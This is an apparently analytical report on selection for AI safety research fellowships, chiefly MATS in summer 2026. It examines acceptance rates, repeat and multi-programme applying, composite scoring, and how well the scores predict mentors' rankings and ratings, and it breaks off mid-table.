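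Whether places at MATS kept up with applications again depends on which applications are counted. Its offers rose by about 24% between summer 2025 and summer 2026. Places fell behind if completed applications rose by 52%, but outpaced demand if first-stage applications fell by 7%. Over the longer run places clearly fell behind, since the acceptance rate dropped from 33% to single figures, but most of that drop may have come before the two years the guess covers.

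The average acceptance rate could also stay constant while some programmes become much harder to enter. SPAR and Anthropic together took about 332 people from 3,700 applications in autumn 2025, or 9.0%. If SPAR's places and applications both grew by half, while Anthropic received 2,500 applications for the same 32 places, the combined rate would rise to 9.5%. Anthropic's own rate would fall from 1.6% to 1.3%, and SPAR's would not change. Part-time remote places are the easiest kind to add, so this could well be happening across the field.

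Some fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, so the number of places filled can understate a programme's capacity.

### How many fellows there are

*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of hiring and training in the field, estimates the number of people finishing research fellowships in 2026 at 2,000 to 2,500, but doesn't break the total down by programme. Its author puts many of the acceptance rates below 3%, based on her own fellowship research, which she described as "coming soon" and which doesn't seem to have appeared yet. She mentions that she had been around AI safety for only four months.

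Still, the total is plausible. The *Roadmap* cites a figure of more than 400 SPAR participants, which is consistent with a round 50% larger than autumn's 300. Two such rounds in a year would mean 800 people, and three MATS rounds would add about 340 if the autumn round is as large as the summer one. Those two programmes would then supply about half of the total, leaving around 1,000 people for all the others. The review separately estimates that there are 15 to 20 governance and policy fellowships, with several hundred people finishing each year.

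Counting fellows overstates how much research time the programmes provide, because some fellows are part-time. If SPAR's part-time participants average 12 hours a week, 400 of them work as many hours as 120 people working 40 hours a week, so a record SPAR round provides roughly as much research time as one MATS cohort before extensions.

The total also looks large next to the number of jobs. 80,000 Hours' headcount for 2025 and Kidd's growth rate for the field imply around 250 additional jobs a year, or one for every eight to ten people finishing a fellowship. The real ratio is probably less severe, because some fellows are students who will return to their degrees, some already have jobs in the field, and people who leave create vacancies too. But the gap is wide enough that doubling fellowship places could mostly add to the number of people looking for jobs, at least until employers can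 hire faster.

### What the places are for

Most places at MATS are for experiments on AI models. Of the 126 people offered places in summer 2026, 107 had chosen the empirical track, 36 theory, 20 technical governance, 17 policy and strategy, and 6 compute infrastructure. Applicants could choose more than one track, so these numbers add up to more than 126. The overall success rate was 5.7%. It was highest among those who chose the empirical track, at 6.4%, compared with 3.8% for policy and strategy and 2.2% for compute infrastructure, a nearly threefold difference between the empirical and compute tracks.

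SPAR covers a wider range of subjects. Its spring 2026 round was the first to include biosecurity, and its 137 projects range from detecting signs of deception inside a model to finding regulatory precedents for screening orders of synthetic DNA. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, Garg sorted the public project lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp by research theme to see where senior researchers are "betting" on training newcomers. A project list is a good guide to what mentors want done but a weaker guide to how many people will do it, because a SPAR project takes three or four people on average, while MATS has barely more than one fellow per mentor.

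MATS has since added a biosecurity track and a founding and field-building track for people who want to start organisations or training programmes. It justifies the latter on *Find your fit in AI safety research* by calling the field's bottleneck "increasingly organizational". If MATS is right, a place for a founder could be worth more than another place for an experimenter, even though an acceptance rate would count them equally, because a successful founder creates jobs for other fellows.

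## Applications are not people: repeat and parallel applying

Suppose 2,000 people want an AI safety fellowship and five programmes have 50 places each. If everyone applies to all five, each programme gets 2,000 applications and has places for 2.5% of them. But the programmes have 250 places in total, so 12.5% of people get one. If each person applied to only one programme, and the applications were spread evenly, each programme would get 400 and both figures would be 12.5%.

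Programmes also have to make more offers than they have places, because some people get several offers and can accept only one. If all five programmes ranked the applicants identically, the same 250 people would each get five offers, so it would take 1,250 offers to fill 250 places. Each programme would make offers to 12.5% of its applicants, which is also a person's chance of getting in. If the programmes picked at random, few people would get more than one offer, and about 263 offers would fill the places. Each programme's offer rate would then be 2.6%, though 12.5% of people would still get in. An offer rate therefore understates people's chances most when programmes disagree about whom they want.

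MATS made 126 offers for summer 2026, and 108 people accepted one, according to *Stream–applicant matching*, another analysis from the unsigned MATS selection site. About one offer in seven went unused, but the analysis doesn't give reasons, so we can't tell how many people turned MATS down for another fellowship.

### Trying the same programme again

About 26% of the summer 2026 applicants to MATS had applied before, according to *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* These returners were more likely than first-timers to be ranked by at least one stream as people it would take (15.2% versus 6.2%).

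The analysis's numbers don't support very well its claim that most of this gap comes from the stages before mentors get involved. Among empirical-track applicants who reached mentor review, streams ranked 25.9% of returners and 14.6% of first-timers. The ratio is smaller than in the full pool (1.8 instead of 2.4), but the gap in percentage points is larger. The two groups also had almost the same average composite score, which MATS used to decide whose applications mentors would see. Mentors seem to have preferred returners for reasons the score didn't measure.

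The comparison may overstate the gap, though, because it covers 791 people, while *How many applicants made it to each stage?* counts only 638 empirical-track applicants at mentor review. Both count 147 ranked applicants. The 153 extra people in the comparison may have applied to streams but been eliminated before any mentor read their applications. If all 153 were first-timers, the figure for first-timers at mentor review would be 20.8%, and the gap would shrink to about five percentage points.

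MATS suggests three reasons why repeat applicants do better. Rejected people who haven't improved may not reapply, repeat applicants may have thought more about AI safety, and they may write a better application the second time.

The first reason could explain the whole gap. Suppose a tenth of first-timers are strong candidates with a 30% chance of being ranked, and everyone else has a 3.5% chance. Streams would then rank about 6% of first-timers. If strong candidates who weren't ranked are ten times as likely to reapply as the other unranked applicants, they will make up about 45% of returners, and streams will rank about 15% of returners even though nobody has improved.

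Practice at applying should help most on the general form and less in a mentor's trial task or interview. If repeat applicants still do better than first-time applicants at mentor review, that is some evidence of self-selection or real improvement, although they may also have practised answering mentors' questions.

If self-selection explains the gap, many returners were already good enough the first time, which suggests that MATS was short of places or misjudged them. If people really improve between rounds, the rejected pool contains people who will be useful in a year or so. If returners are just better at filling in forms, the gap is weak evidence for either conclusion. To tell which explanation is right, MATS would need to know when each returner last applied and how far they got, but its form only records whether they have applied before. *MATS fellow selection* recommends tracking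 both.

Because people can reapply, the acceptance rate for one round also understates the chance of eventually getting in. Suppose every round were like summer 2026, with 1,633 new applicants, 567 returners and 126 offers, and nobody got an offer twice. Then 7.7% of people who applied would eventually get an offer (126 of 1,633), compared with 5.7% of applicants in any one round (126 of 2,200).

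For the same reason, adding up the applications from each round overstates the number of people who applied. The five rounds in *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* received 7,022 completed applications. If 26% of the applications in each round came from returning applicants, the total represents about 5,200 people, plus some who first applied before summer 2024.

US medical schools have a similar share of returning applicants. The EDU Ledger's *Medical school enrollment surpasses 100,000 for first time as applicant pool rebounds* gives a first-time share of 76.5% for 2025–26, so 23.5% had applied before. The total number of applicants rose by 5.3% that year and the number of first-timers by 8.4%, so the number of returners fell by about 4%. For MATS, the returning share is available for only one round, so we don't know how much of its recent growth came from new people.

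### Applying to several streams

Applicants to MATS can also apply to many streams at once. *Does applying to more streams improve an applicant's chances?* covers 1,059 people, who made about 8,900 stream applications, an average of 8.4 each. MATS made 126 offers, equal to 5.7% of its number of applicants but 1.4% of the number of these stream applications. The 160 people who applied to the most streams made 40% of the stream applications.

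Counting applicants by track can also count the same person more than once. Adding up the applicants to each MATS track gives 3,465, although 2,203 people applied. The effect was smaller in an early summer round at ERA, which then covered other catastrophic risks as well as AI. That round received 631 applications from 556 people because some applied in more than one subject. Its 31 fellows equalled 4.9% of applications and 5.6% of applicants.

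To show whether applying to more streams helps, the table compares the share of MATS applicants whom at least one stream ranked with the share expected if each stream application had an independent 5% chance of being ranked.

| Streams applied to | Applicants | Ranked by at least one | Expected at an independent 5% each | Average composite score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 219 | 5.5% | 7% | 1.29 |
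| 3–5 | 246 | 18.7% | 18% | 1.37 |
| 6–10 | 292 | 17.5% | 33% | 2.07 |
| 11–15 | 142 | 26.8% | 47% | 2.32 |
| 16–20 | 78 | 29.5% | 60% | 2.67 |
| More than 20 | 82 | 23.2% | 74% | 2.51 |

MATS concludes that strong candidates apply more widely and that the number of streams itself makes little difference. But in the statistical model that includes both the number of streams and the composite score, the number of streams has the larger weight (0.28 against 0.19, on a common scale).

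The table suggests that applying to three to five streams is better than applying to one or two, but that applying to more adds little. People who applied to three to five streams had about the same average score as those who applied to one or two, but streams ranked them more than three times as often. Above five, success rises slowly even though the applicants have much higher scores. This may be because streams largely agree about whom they want, or because people who write many applications write worse ones. The composite score was designed for the empirical track, so comparisons that include other tracks are rough.

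*My MATS 11.0 application experience*, written by a successful applicant, describes answering 14 questions for nine streams in the autumn 2026 round, about 4,500 words in all. Eight streams rejected the application. The applicant regrets ignoring MATS's advice that extra streams add little, and recommends choosing three to five.

Still, applying widely helped some people. According to *Stream–applicant matching*, 66 of the 108 people who accepted a place in summer 2026 joined one of their top three streams, but 24 joined one they had ranked fourth or lower. A strict limit of three streams might have kept some of those 24 out. MATS has considered a soft limit of ten, which would have cut about 2,300 stream applications in summer 2026, roughly a quarter of the total.

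### Applying to several programmes

Nobody seems to have published a count of the distinct people who apply to AI safety fellowships, or a survey of how much their applicant pools overlap. The best evidence is a few personal accounts.

The applicant who spent 22 hours on MATS kept a log for seven programmes, including the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) and Mentorship for Alignment Research Students (MARS).

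| Programme | Hours | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SPAR | 9 | Offer |
| MATS | 22 | Rejected after a trial task |
| CHAI | 3 | No decision yet |
| MARS | About 4 | Rejected in the second round |
| Astra | 15.5, plus a coding test shared with MATS | Offer, accepted |
| ERA | 3.5 | Offer |
| LASR Labs | 4 | Withdrew before the final interview |

One person therefore submitted seven applications and spent about 60 hours on them. SPAR was part-time and came first, so the applicant could do both SPAR and Astra, but had to give up the ERA place. Programmes can also differ a lot in their decisions. The applicant got an offer from ERA but not from MATS, although they believed ERA was far more selective. SPAR initially rejected them from every project because of a misunderstanding about how selection worked. This surprised two mentors who had interviewed them, and the applicant got in after contacting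 the organisers.

Later applications took less work. Many programmes asked questions similar to those on the MATS form, so the applicant could reuse polished answers. Astra accepted the same references and coding score as MATS, but Constellation's *Astra Fellowship Empirical Stream* page lists four stages, including trial tasks and an interview.

The applicant who applied to nine MATS streams spent 35 to 40 hours on their MATS applications alone. Astra and OpenAI's own fellowship rejected them before they joined a MATS stream run by OpenAI's safety team. All three programmes ran in autumn 2026, so this applicant appeared in three pools but could fill only one place.

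Some people apply for years without success. A commenter under *I am unable to get any AI safety related fellowships*, who advises decision-makers at large technology companies and has had work cited in parliament, reports being rejected by every advertised AI safety fellowship, every year, for at least five years. One person applying this often could account for dozens of rejections.

These people may not be typical, and those who publish detailed logs are probably unusually keen. But programme records give rough limits on how many people applied and what share could get a place. MATS, Pivotal, SPAR and Anthropic received about 6,700 applications for about 480 places in the recent rounds for which the last section gave figures. If nobody applied to more than one, there were 6,700 people and about 7% could get a place. If everyone who applied to the three smaller pools also applied to MATS,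 there were only about 2,200 people and up to 22% could get one. The true figures are somewhere between these limits, but we can't narrow them down without knowing how much the pools overlapped.

### Why people apply anyway

Pivotal published a calculator to help people decide whether its fellowship was worth applying to. It treats an application as a bet:

Expected value = P × (F + I − A) + L − C

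P is the chance of success and F is the financial value of the fellowship. I is the value of its other benefits, such as mentorship, contacts and doing good. A is what the applicant would earn or gain otherwise. L is the value of what they learn from applying, which Pivotal sets at £10. C is the cost of the time they spend on an application, which Pivotal estimates at two to four hours.

In one of Pivotal's examples, an undergraduate values her time at £20 an hour and thinks she has a 2% chance of being accepted. The stipend and benefits are worth £7,500, she values the intangible benefits at £8,000, and she would otherwise earn £3,000. A four-hour application costs her £80 of time, so its expected value is 0.02 × £12,500 + £10 − £80 = £180. At Pivotal's estimated base rate of 3.5%, the expected value is £368. She breaks even at a 0.56% chance, or about one in 180.

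Applying is a much worse bet for someone with a good job. Pivotal's other example is an early-career professional with a 10% chance of getting a place, whose time is worth £60 an hour and whose current job would pay £16,000. If the intangible benefits are worth £10,000, a three-hour application loses £20 on average for an ordinary place and gains £180 for a senior one, which pays £2,000 more. If the professional can finish in two hours, applying for an ordinary place gains £40 on average. With a 3.5% chance, a three-hour application wouldn't be worthwhile for either place.

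Most of these results depend on how much someone values the intangible benefits. Without them, the undergraduate's application is worth only £20 at a 2% chance, and the professional would lose money by taking either place. Pivotal acknowledges that the value of these benefits is very hard to estimate.

Pivotal expects the chance of success to be even harder to judge. If the odds are as uneven as one reader of its guide suspected, the base rate is little help. Suppose a tenth of applicants have a 30% chance. For the average to be 3.5%, everyone else must have a chance of about 0.56%, which is the undergraduate's break-even point. Applying would then be well worth it if she were in the top tenth, but otherwise would gain her nothing on average. Pivotal suggests looking at past fellows, but warns against relying on them too heavily because their backgrounds vary.

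The same reader raised another problem with the calculator. Many people already submit as many applications as they have energy for, so applying to Pivotal replaces an application elsewhere, perhaps one with better odds. Rejections are demoralising, and most come without feedback, so applicants learn little from them. The guide's author replied that people can include much of this in the value they put on their time. He thought what someone would do during the fellowship mattered more, since the fellowship lasts over 100 times as long as the application.

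If one application is worth making for someone like the undergraduate, though, many are. Suppose she can apply to several similar programmes and has an independent 2% chance at each. She can accept only one place, so each further application is worth a little less than the one before. The fifth is still worth about £161, and on these numbers she should make more than sixty. In reality she would get tired, and programmes' decisions aren't independent, but it's easy to see why people apply to seven.

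Her applications also affect other people. In the five-programme example, suppose everyone else applies to one programme and she applies to all five. If selection is random, her chance rises from 12.5% to about 49%. But if everyone applies to all five, each person's chance is 12.5% again. At three hours an application, applicants then spend 30,000 hours instead of 6,000 competing for the same 250 places. If reviewers spend twenty minutes on each application, their work rises from about 670 hours to about 3,300. Pivotal similarly says in its notes that applying slightly lowers other people's chances and greatly raises your own.

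Real programmes may benefit from this effort, since a strong candidate whom one programme misses has a chance at another. But programmes can easily underestimate how much time their applications take. ERA told applicants to spend no more than two hours on its form. The 17 fellows who answered a survey had spent 6.8 hours on average, and one had spent 20. If all 556 applicants had averaged 6.8 hours, the form alone would have taken them nearly 3,800 hours. Fellows may well have spent longer on it than rejected applicants, so the true total was probably lower.

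Programmes also repeat each other's assessments of the same candidates. In *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety*, an interviewer suggests that fellowships write letters of recommendation for strong candidates they reject, so that similar programmes can spend less time assessing them. This would work only if programmes trusted one another's judgement, and the interviewer suspects that MATS, Astra or Anthropic would have to start the practice. ERA has done something similar on a small scale, forwarding some of its candidates to MATS and other programmes.

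### What colleges and hospitals count

Many US colleges share an application form, the Common App, so applicants can be counted separately from applications. Hughes, Correa and colleagues (2026), in *End-of-season report, 2025–2026*, counted 1,527,328 people who made 10,786,782 applications, an average of 7.06 each. Since 2016–17, the number of people had grown by 70% and the number of applications by 154%. If places had grown in line with people, places per application would still have fallen by a third. Some of the rise probably reflects the growth in member colleges from 701 to 1,146, since applications to the new members would previously have gone uncounted.

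Medical residencies, the hospital training posts that American doctors take after medical school, are an even more extreme case. In emergency medicine, 4,093 people made 210,975 applications in 2025–26, according to CORD, the specialty's council of residency directors. They made an average of almost 52 applications each, although the median was 42.

Applying more widely doesn't reliably lead to a post. In a National Resident Matching Program survey (NRMP, 2021), people who failed to get a residency had applied to slightly more programmes than those who succeeded. Weaker candidates may apply more widely as insurance, which would be the reverse of the pattern at MATS. Only 21% of those surveyed responded, and they reported their own numbers.

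Residencies have had some success in reducing the number of applications. In diagnostic radiology, applications per person have fallen by 20% since 2023, to 59, and the average programme now gets a third fewer than at the peak. APDR, the association of radiology programme directors, links the fall to preference signalling, which lets applicants tell a limited number of programmes that they are especially interested. AAMC's *Update from Leadership* reports that applications per person are down across all groups of residency applicants. AAMC gives some of the credit to better information about programmes, so signalling may not be the only cause.

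AI safety programmes could use a shared applicant list to count the people behind their applications, even if they kept separate forms. Suppose MATS and Pivotal compared their summer 2026 lists and found 500 people on both. Their roughly 3,000 applications would represent about 2,500 people. With more programmes and several years of data, they could see how many people never get an offer anywhere and whether growth in applications comes from newcomers or from the same people applying more often. Kairos, which runs SPAR, has been piloting a shared talent pool called Talent Commons.

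A common application would save applicants some time, but it could also lead them to apply to many more programmes, as a shared form may have done in college admissions. Letting applicants signal a preference for only a few programmes might help prevent that. A common application would also need an organiser that both programmes and applicants trust. Someone who had run dozens of hiring rounds for different organisations looked into a more ambitious shared service and decided that it wouldn't save enough staff time to cover its cost.

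A shared list would avoid much of that work, but it would need applicants' consent and a record of how far each person got at each programme. Its most useful figure would be the number of people that two or more programmes wanted but none had room for. Those people would be good candidates for extra places, and no programme can identify them from its own acceptance rate.

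## Inside one selection round: MATS in Summer 2026

In summer 2026, mentors at MATS ranked 63 applicants for whom the programme then had no place. That's half the number who got offers (126), but far fewer than the 2,014 applicants whom no mentor ranked. Those 2,014 left the selection process at four points, for quite different reasons.

| Step | People left | Lost at this step | Share of all 2,077 people without an offer | What decided it |
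|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | | | |
| Passed the first screen | 1,991 | 212 | 10% | A language model's check against a minimum standard |
| Reached mentor review | 804 | 1,187 | 57% | The composite score, or another track's version of it |
| Tested, interviewed or otherwise engaged by a stream | 519 | 285 | 14% | Streams' reading of applications |
| Ranked by at least one stream | 189 | 330 | 16% | Tests, interviews and mentors' preferences |
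| Received an offer | 126 | 63 | 3% | Room in the cohort |

The table uses MATS's stage counts, from the unsigned selection site. Just before mentor review, MATS cut the pool to a size mentors could read, and that cut accounted for more than half of the people who missed out.

Some pages on the site instead count everyone with a list of streams they applied to. This gives 1,059 people at mentor review rather than 804, and 791 rather than 638 on the empirical track. The site's figure of "about 600" is the number of people MATS meant to admit by composite score on the empirical track.

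Mentors ranked none of the extra people in the higher count, so the share of reviewed applicants who made a mentor's list was 24% by the lower count and 18% by the higher one. Most of the site's analyses of the empirical track use 791, as do the percentages below unless stated otherwise.

### The first screen

A language model screened the applications against a minimum standard, with no quota, and removed 212 people who clearly fell short. No mentor ranked any of them, so we don't know how many a mentor would have wanted.

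The same model advised streams on individual applicants, using four labels from "strong advance" to "strong reject". *How well did the LLM's stream recommendations match actual rankings?* compares 9,143 of these labels with the rankings from 46 streams. Streams ranked 5.9% of the applications marked "strong advance", 2.1% of those marked "lean advance" and 0.7% of those marked for rejection.

The labels seem to put applicants in a sensible rough order, but they can't show whether the first screen removed the right people. The site's author calls the reject labels highly accurate, but streams ranked under 3% of all these applications, so almost any label would have predicted rejection well. Mentors also saw the labels before they chose, and some may have skipped people because of them.

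### The composite score

People who passed the screen went on to a second stage, where a language model again did the marking. *Would 10.0 features have improved on 9.0's review approach?* gives a simplified account of how it read a CV. It labelled each skill or topic "familiar", "applied" or "expert". "Applied" required evidence of use in a project or job, and "expert" required something like publications or leadership. These labels fed into ratings of the applicant's attributes, which MATS combined into one score for the empirical track:

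Composite = 0.50 × research skills × relevance + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Technical execution = 0.50 × machine-learning engineering + 0.30 × software engineering + 0.20 × mathematics

Relevance is 1 if the applicant's experience directly matches the streams they want, 0.85 if it is adjacent and 0.60 if it is distant. The composite runs from 0 to 4. An applicant who gets a 3 on every rating has a composite of 3.0 with directly relevant experience but 2.4 with distant experience. The average at mentor review was 2.46. The score therefore measures both ability and fit with that season's projects, so a strong researcher from a distant field could rank below a weaker one who had already worked on the right topic.

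MATS chose the weights by judgement. *Are the composite weights right?* works out which weights would best have predicted mentors' choices among 480 reviewed applicants. Research skills would count for 57%, mathematics for 23%, software engineering for 15%, soft skills for 5% and machine-learning engineering for 0%. The improvement over the official formula was too small to be sure of, and weighting all five ratings equally did as well as that formula. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* finds that extra measures, including a coding test and a score for how applicants prioritised AI risks, didn't clearly help either.

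MATS made the cut at roughly the 600th person, mostly because mentors couldn't read many more applications. Streams received about 200 applications each on average. If everyone who passed the first screen had applied to as many streams as those who made the cut, the average would have been over 360. At ten minutes per application, reading them would have taken about 60 hours per stream instead of 33, before any test or interview. A programme with more reading time could have let more people through.

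The score still partly predicts whom mentors want. *Does the composite score predict stream rankings?* measures this with AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen ranked applicant has a higher score than a randomly chosen unranked one. A score unrelated to mentors' rankings would give 0.5. The AUC is 0.82 across the whole empirical track, but that overstates how well the score predicts mentors' choices, because MATS had kept most low scorers away from mentors. Among people who reached mentor review, it's 0.68, so mentors ranked plenty of people with lower scores than others they passed over.

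The same analysis divides the 1,683 empirical-track applicants into fifths by score. The last column here is calculated from its other figures.

| Composite score | Applicants | Reached mentor review | Ranked, out of all applicants | Ranked, out of those reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 336 | 16% | 0.9% | 5% |
| Second | 337 | 30% | 2.7% | 9% |
| Third | 337 | 31% | 3.0% | 10% |
| Fourth | 335 | 58% | 8.4% | 14% |
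| Highest fifth | 338 | 99.7% | 28.7% | 29% |

Applicants in the highest fifth were 32 times as likely to make a mentor's list as those in the lowest. Most of that gap arose because the highest fifth were more likely to get a review. Among applicants whom mentors could consider, the highest fifth were about five times as likely to make a list as the lowest.

*How does composite percentile predict outcomes in detail?* covers 575 reviewed applicants, split into tenths by score. Mentors ranked 19% of the lowest tenth, 7% of the second, 30% of the third and under 2% of the fourth. These figures don't support the site's claim of a "strong composite floor" below which mentors rank almost nobody, or its suggestion to reject the bottom 30 to 40% of the review pool automatically. Rejecting the bottom three tenths would have removed 32 of the 130 applicants mentors ranked, though some of those 32 may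 have reached review by special routes. In the larger sample above, a third of the ranked people (50 of 147) scored outside the highest fifth.

### People who got a review despite low scores

Some of the low scorers who reached mentors had probably chosen a second track and qualified there. Others came through special routes that MATS opened alongside the composite cut. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* examines these routes, which offer the most direct evidence on people whom the cut would otherwise have stopped.

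The largest group was 118 people MATS picked using the language model's stream recommendations, which marked them as suitable for a particular stream despite their scores. Mentors ranked 13 of them, or 11%. The rule for picking them was probably stricter than a plain "advance" recommendation, since nine in ten of the applications that streams received had one.

These 118 people were therefore not a random sample of those below the cut. Their average score was 2.25, closer to the average for everyone reviewed (2.46) than for people who never reached review (1.78). Streams tested, interviewed or otherwise engaged 45% of them, compared with 50% of all reviewed applicants. Mentors then ranked 11% of them, compared with 19% of all reviewed applicants. Because the sample is small, the true ranking rate for people like them could be anywhere from 7% to 18%.

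It may be fairer to compare the 118 added applicants with other reviewed applicants outside the top fifth. Mentors also ranked 11% of that group, whether or not the 118 are included. So the added applicants did about as well as others with middling scores. The composite cut didn't neatly separate the people mentors wanted from those they didn't.

The site also has a comparison group of the 14 lowest-scoring people who reached mentor review in the regular way. Mentors ranked none of them. Their average composite was just 0.06, which is too low for the top 600, so they most likely got in through another track's rubric. Since they aren't the people who only just made the cut, comparing them with the 118 shows little about where the cut should have been. The group is also so small that if each member had had an 11% chance of being ranked, mentors would still have ranked none of them about one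 time in five.

Another route admitted 14 people with coding-test results in the top 10%, and mentors ranked five. Their average composite was 2.55, slightly above the average for the review pool, so they can't have been far below the cut. The site's author concludes that this route "added clear value", but bases this only on a comparison with the 14 people who averaged 0.06.

Another 14 were trainees of a mentor who runs his own selection process. They had missed the composite cut, and streams ranked eight of them (57%). Streams also ranked five of the nine trainees of his who had made the cut (56%). The rates are almost the same even though the second group had much higher scores. That may only reflect the mentor's own preferences, if he ranked them himself.

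We can use the table of fifths to estimate how many more people mentors would have ranked if they had reviewed everyone. If the 892 unreviewed empirical-track applicants were as appealing as reviewed applicants in the same fifth, mentors would have ranked about 80 of them, or 9%. This is probably too high, because many low scorers who did get a review had something else in their favour, such as the model's recommendation. Still, it suggests that mentors would not have ranked most of the people below the cut even after reviewing them, but might have ranked a few dozen.

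### Why mentors' lists are short

Streams can rank as many people as they like but typically list only their top five to fifteen. *How consistent are streams with the central composite?* gives the lengths of 25 lists with at least five names. The median length was seven names and the longest was 24.

NMS, which runs a matching system for training posts, has a different rule. Its *Strategy for Ranking* tells programmes to rank every acceptable applicant and nobody else. If MATS streams did the same, their lists would show fairly accurately how many applicants mentors considered good enough. But a mentor with room for two fellows has little reason to rank thirty acceptable applicants, so an applicant may be missing from the list only because the mentor had already ranked enough people.

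One large stream shows how much a rejection can depend on space and taste. It considered about 600 people, and 87 completed its five-hour engineering test. Together, they spent 435 hours on the test for six offers. According to *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?*, the stream rejected 80 people after the test, and 29% of them still made another stream's list.

Many empirical streams also tested research taste by asking applicants to assess a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* reports that 228 of the 393 people who took the test met or exceeded expectations, but mentors ranked only 75 of those 228. Mentors did not rank 29 of the 55 who exceeded expectations. Doing well on one exercise doesn't make someone a good researcher, so not all of the 153 people who did well but went unranked were acceptable. But even if only a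 third were, mentors left about 50 acceptable people off their lists.

Mentors also look for different things. *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* groups streams by research area. Mathematical ability best predicted success in interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models. Software engineering and soft skills mattered most in AI control and oversight, which covers ways to monitor and restrain systems that may be untrustworthy. In streams that test for dangerous capabilities, people with higher soft-skills ratings did slightly worse. So someone who is below one stream's hiring bar can be well above another's.

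Connections may also matter. *10.0 process & design questions* reports that applicants with a referee from an AI safety organisation were more likely to be ranked, apparently by 12.4 percentage points. That could be because such referees know who is good, because their candidates already have relevant experience, or because mentors trust people they know.

The site also has a measure called "passed mentors' bar". For summer 2026 it means receiving an offer or a place on the waitlist, so it counts the same 189 people as the ranked lists rather than everyone mentors might have found acceptable. *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* has counts for four rounds, limited to applicants who gave their gender. Combining its groups gives pass rates of 9.1% in winter 2024–25, 6.6% in summer 2025, 9.7% in winter 2026 and 7.8% in summer 2026. The rates show no clear trend, but the first two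 use a substitute measure, and the third seems to rely on offers alone. None of them separates the effect of mentors' standards from the effect of the number of places available.

### The 63 people without a place

MATS could have made 50% more offers by adding the 63 applicants whom mentors had ranked but who got no offer to the 126 who did. By that measure, the shortage of places looks serious. But those 63 were only 3% of the 2,077 people without an offer, so a rejected applicant shouldn't assume she was one of them. The 50% figure is more useful to a donor who might fund extra places, and the 3% figure to someone interpreting a rejection.

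The number of near misses could be higher because lists are short and most applicants never reached mentors. Adding the roughly 80 extra people from the estimate above brings the total to about 140, or 7% of those without an offer. This total excludes any unreviewed people on other tracks and any acceptable people whom mentors reviewed but didn't list. Even if it were twice as large, it would not include most rejected applicants.

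Some of the 63 may have got in later. In MATS's matching data, 108 people accepted offers, but the programme announced 120 fellows. If the other 12 came from the waitlist, 51 of the 63 were left without a place.

Money alone might not have created places for all 63. MATS made fewer than three offers per stream, so some of them were probably reserves whom a mentor would have taken only if a first choice had dropped out. *MATS mentor selection* provides some evidence that mentors would be willing to take more fellows. It reports that 87 prospective mentors for winter 2024–25 asked for 223 fellows in total, but MATS has grown since then and may not have wanted all of those mentors.

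### Differences by track

The tracks lost applicants at different stages. This table uses the lower counts for mentor review, and applicants who chose several tracks appear in several rows.

| Track | Passed first screen | Of those, reached review | Of those, ranked | Of those, offered a place | Ranked but not offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 95% | 40% | 23% | 73% | 40 |
| Policy and strategy | 90% | 50% | 15% | 57% | 13 |
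| Technical governance | 91% | 46% | 16% | 80% | 5 |
| Theory | 87% | 38% | 33% | 48% | 39 |
| Compute infrastructure | 77% | 32% | 20% | 43% | 8 |

Theory applicants did best at mentor review, where a third of them were ranked, but fewer than half of those ranked got an offer. Of the 63 ranked applicants who got no offer, 39 had chosen theory, compared with 36 of the 126 who got offers. At least 16 of the 63 had chosen both theory and empirical research, and the figures don't show which kind of stream ranked them. Even so, places may have been scarcest for people interested in theory. The overall acceptance rate doesn't show this, and neither does the theory track's rate of 5.2%, which is close to the average of 5.7%.

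Policy applicants were the most likely to reach mentor review after the first screen, but the least likely to be ranked once there. MATS scored them with a different rubric, which replaced technical execution with analytical communication and rated the relevance of their experience to both policy and technical work. *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* gives AUCs of 0.71 for policy and 0.75 for technical governance. Like the 0.82 for the empirical track, these were calculated on a group that includes applicants whose scores had kept them from reaching mentors.

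In the same analysis, streams ranked none of the 91 policy and governance applicants who had low ratings for research skills. At the sample's average rate, streams would have ranked about seven of them. These applicants may have been unsuitable, but the ratings also helped decide who reached mentor review, so mentors may never have considered most of them.

Chances also varied within empirical research. Streams working on control and oversight ranked 9.4% of the people who applied to at least one of them. The figure was 8.6% for dangerous-capability testing, 6.8% for interpretability and 2.8% for security. Only two streams covered security, and they ranked four of their 142 applicants. The low rate could mean that few of the 142 had the right skills, in which case a third security stream might struggle to fill its places. It could also mean that the two streams had little room, and then a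 third would help.

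## How well selection predicts performance, and whether fellows are getting better

Extra places are worth more if the people just below the cut would do about as well as the people above it. This is more likely when selection is less accurate, because more of the rejected applicants are then as good as the fellows.

In the earlier model, where a programme admits the top 5% of a bell curve, the applicant who just missed a place would be weaker than every fellow if selection were perfect. If the selection score had a correlation of 0.9 with true ability, she would be stronger than a randomly chosen fellow about 30% of the time. This rises to 43% at a correlation of 0.5 and 46% at 0.3.

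Noise makes near misses and fellows more alike partly because weaker applicants get in, so near misses can resemble fellows without being good. At a correlation of 0.5, the applicant at the cutoff is on average 0.82 standard deviations above the average applicant, half as far as under perfect selection. With no correlation, both that applicant and the fellows would be average.

### Predicting mentors' ratings

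MATS mentors rate their fellows on domain skill, research execution, AI safety knowledge and mission alignment (roughly, how far a fellow shares the programme's aims). *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?*, from the unsigned selection site, averages the four ratings on a scale of about 1 to 10 and tests how well application information predicts that average in three rounds.

For winter 2024–25, the predictors were a coding-test score, level of education, and separate counts of the skills listed as "familiar", "applied" and "expert". The two later rounds added reviewers' scores for research independence, publication record, technical execution and motivation to work on AI safety. That seems to make five predictors in the first round and nine in the later two.

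The analysis reports R², the share of the variation in ratings that the predictors account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average rating)

An R² of 0 means the formula does no better than guessing the average rating for everyone, and an R² of 1 means it predicts every rating exactly. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the other columns and the number of predictors.

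| Round | Fellows | R² | Average R² if the predictors were random numbers | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2024–25 | 57 | 0.077 | 0.089 | −0.01 |
| Summer 2025 | 67 | 0.339 | 0.136 | 0.23 |
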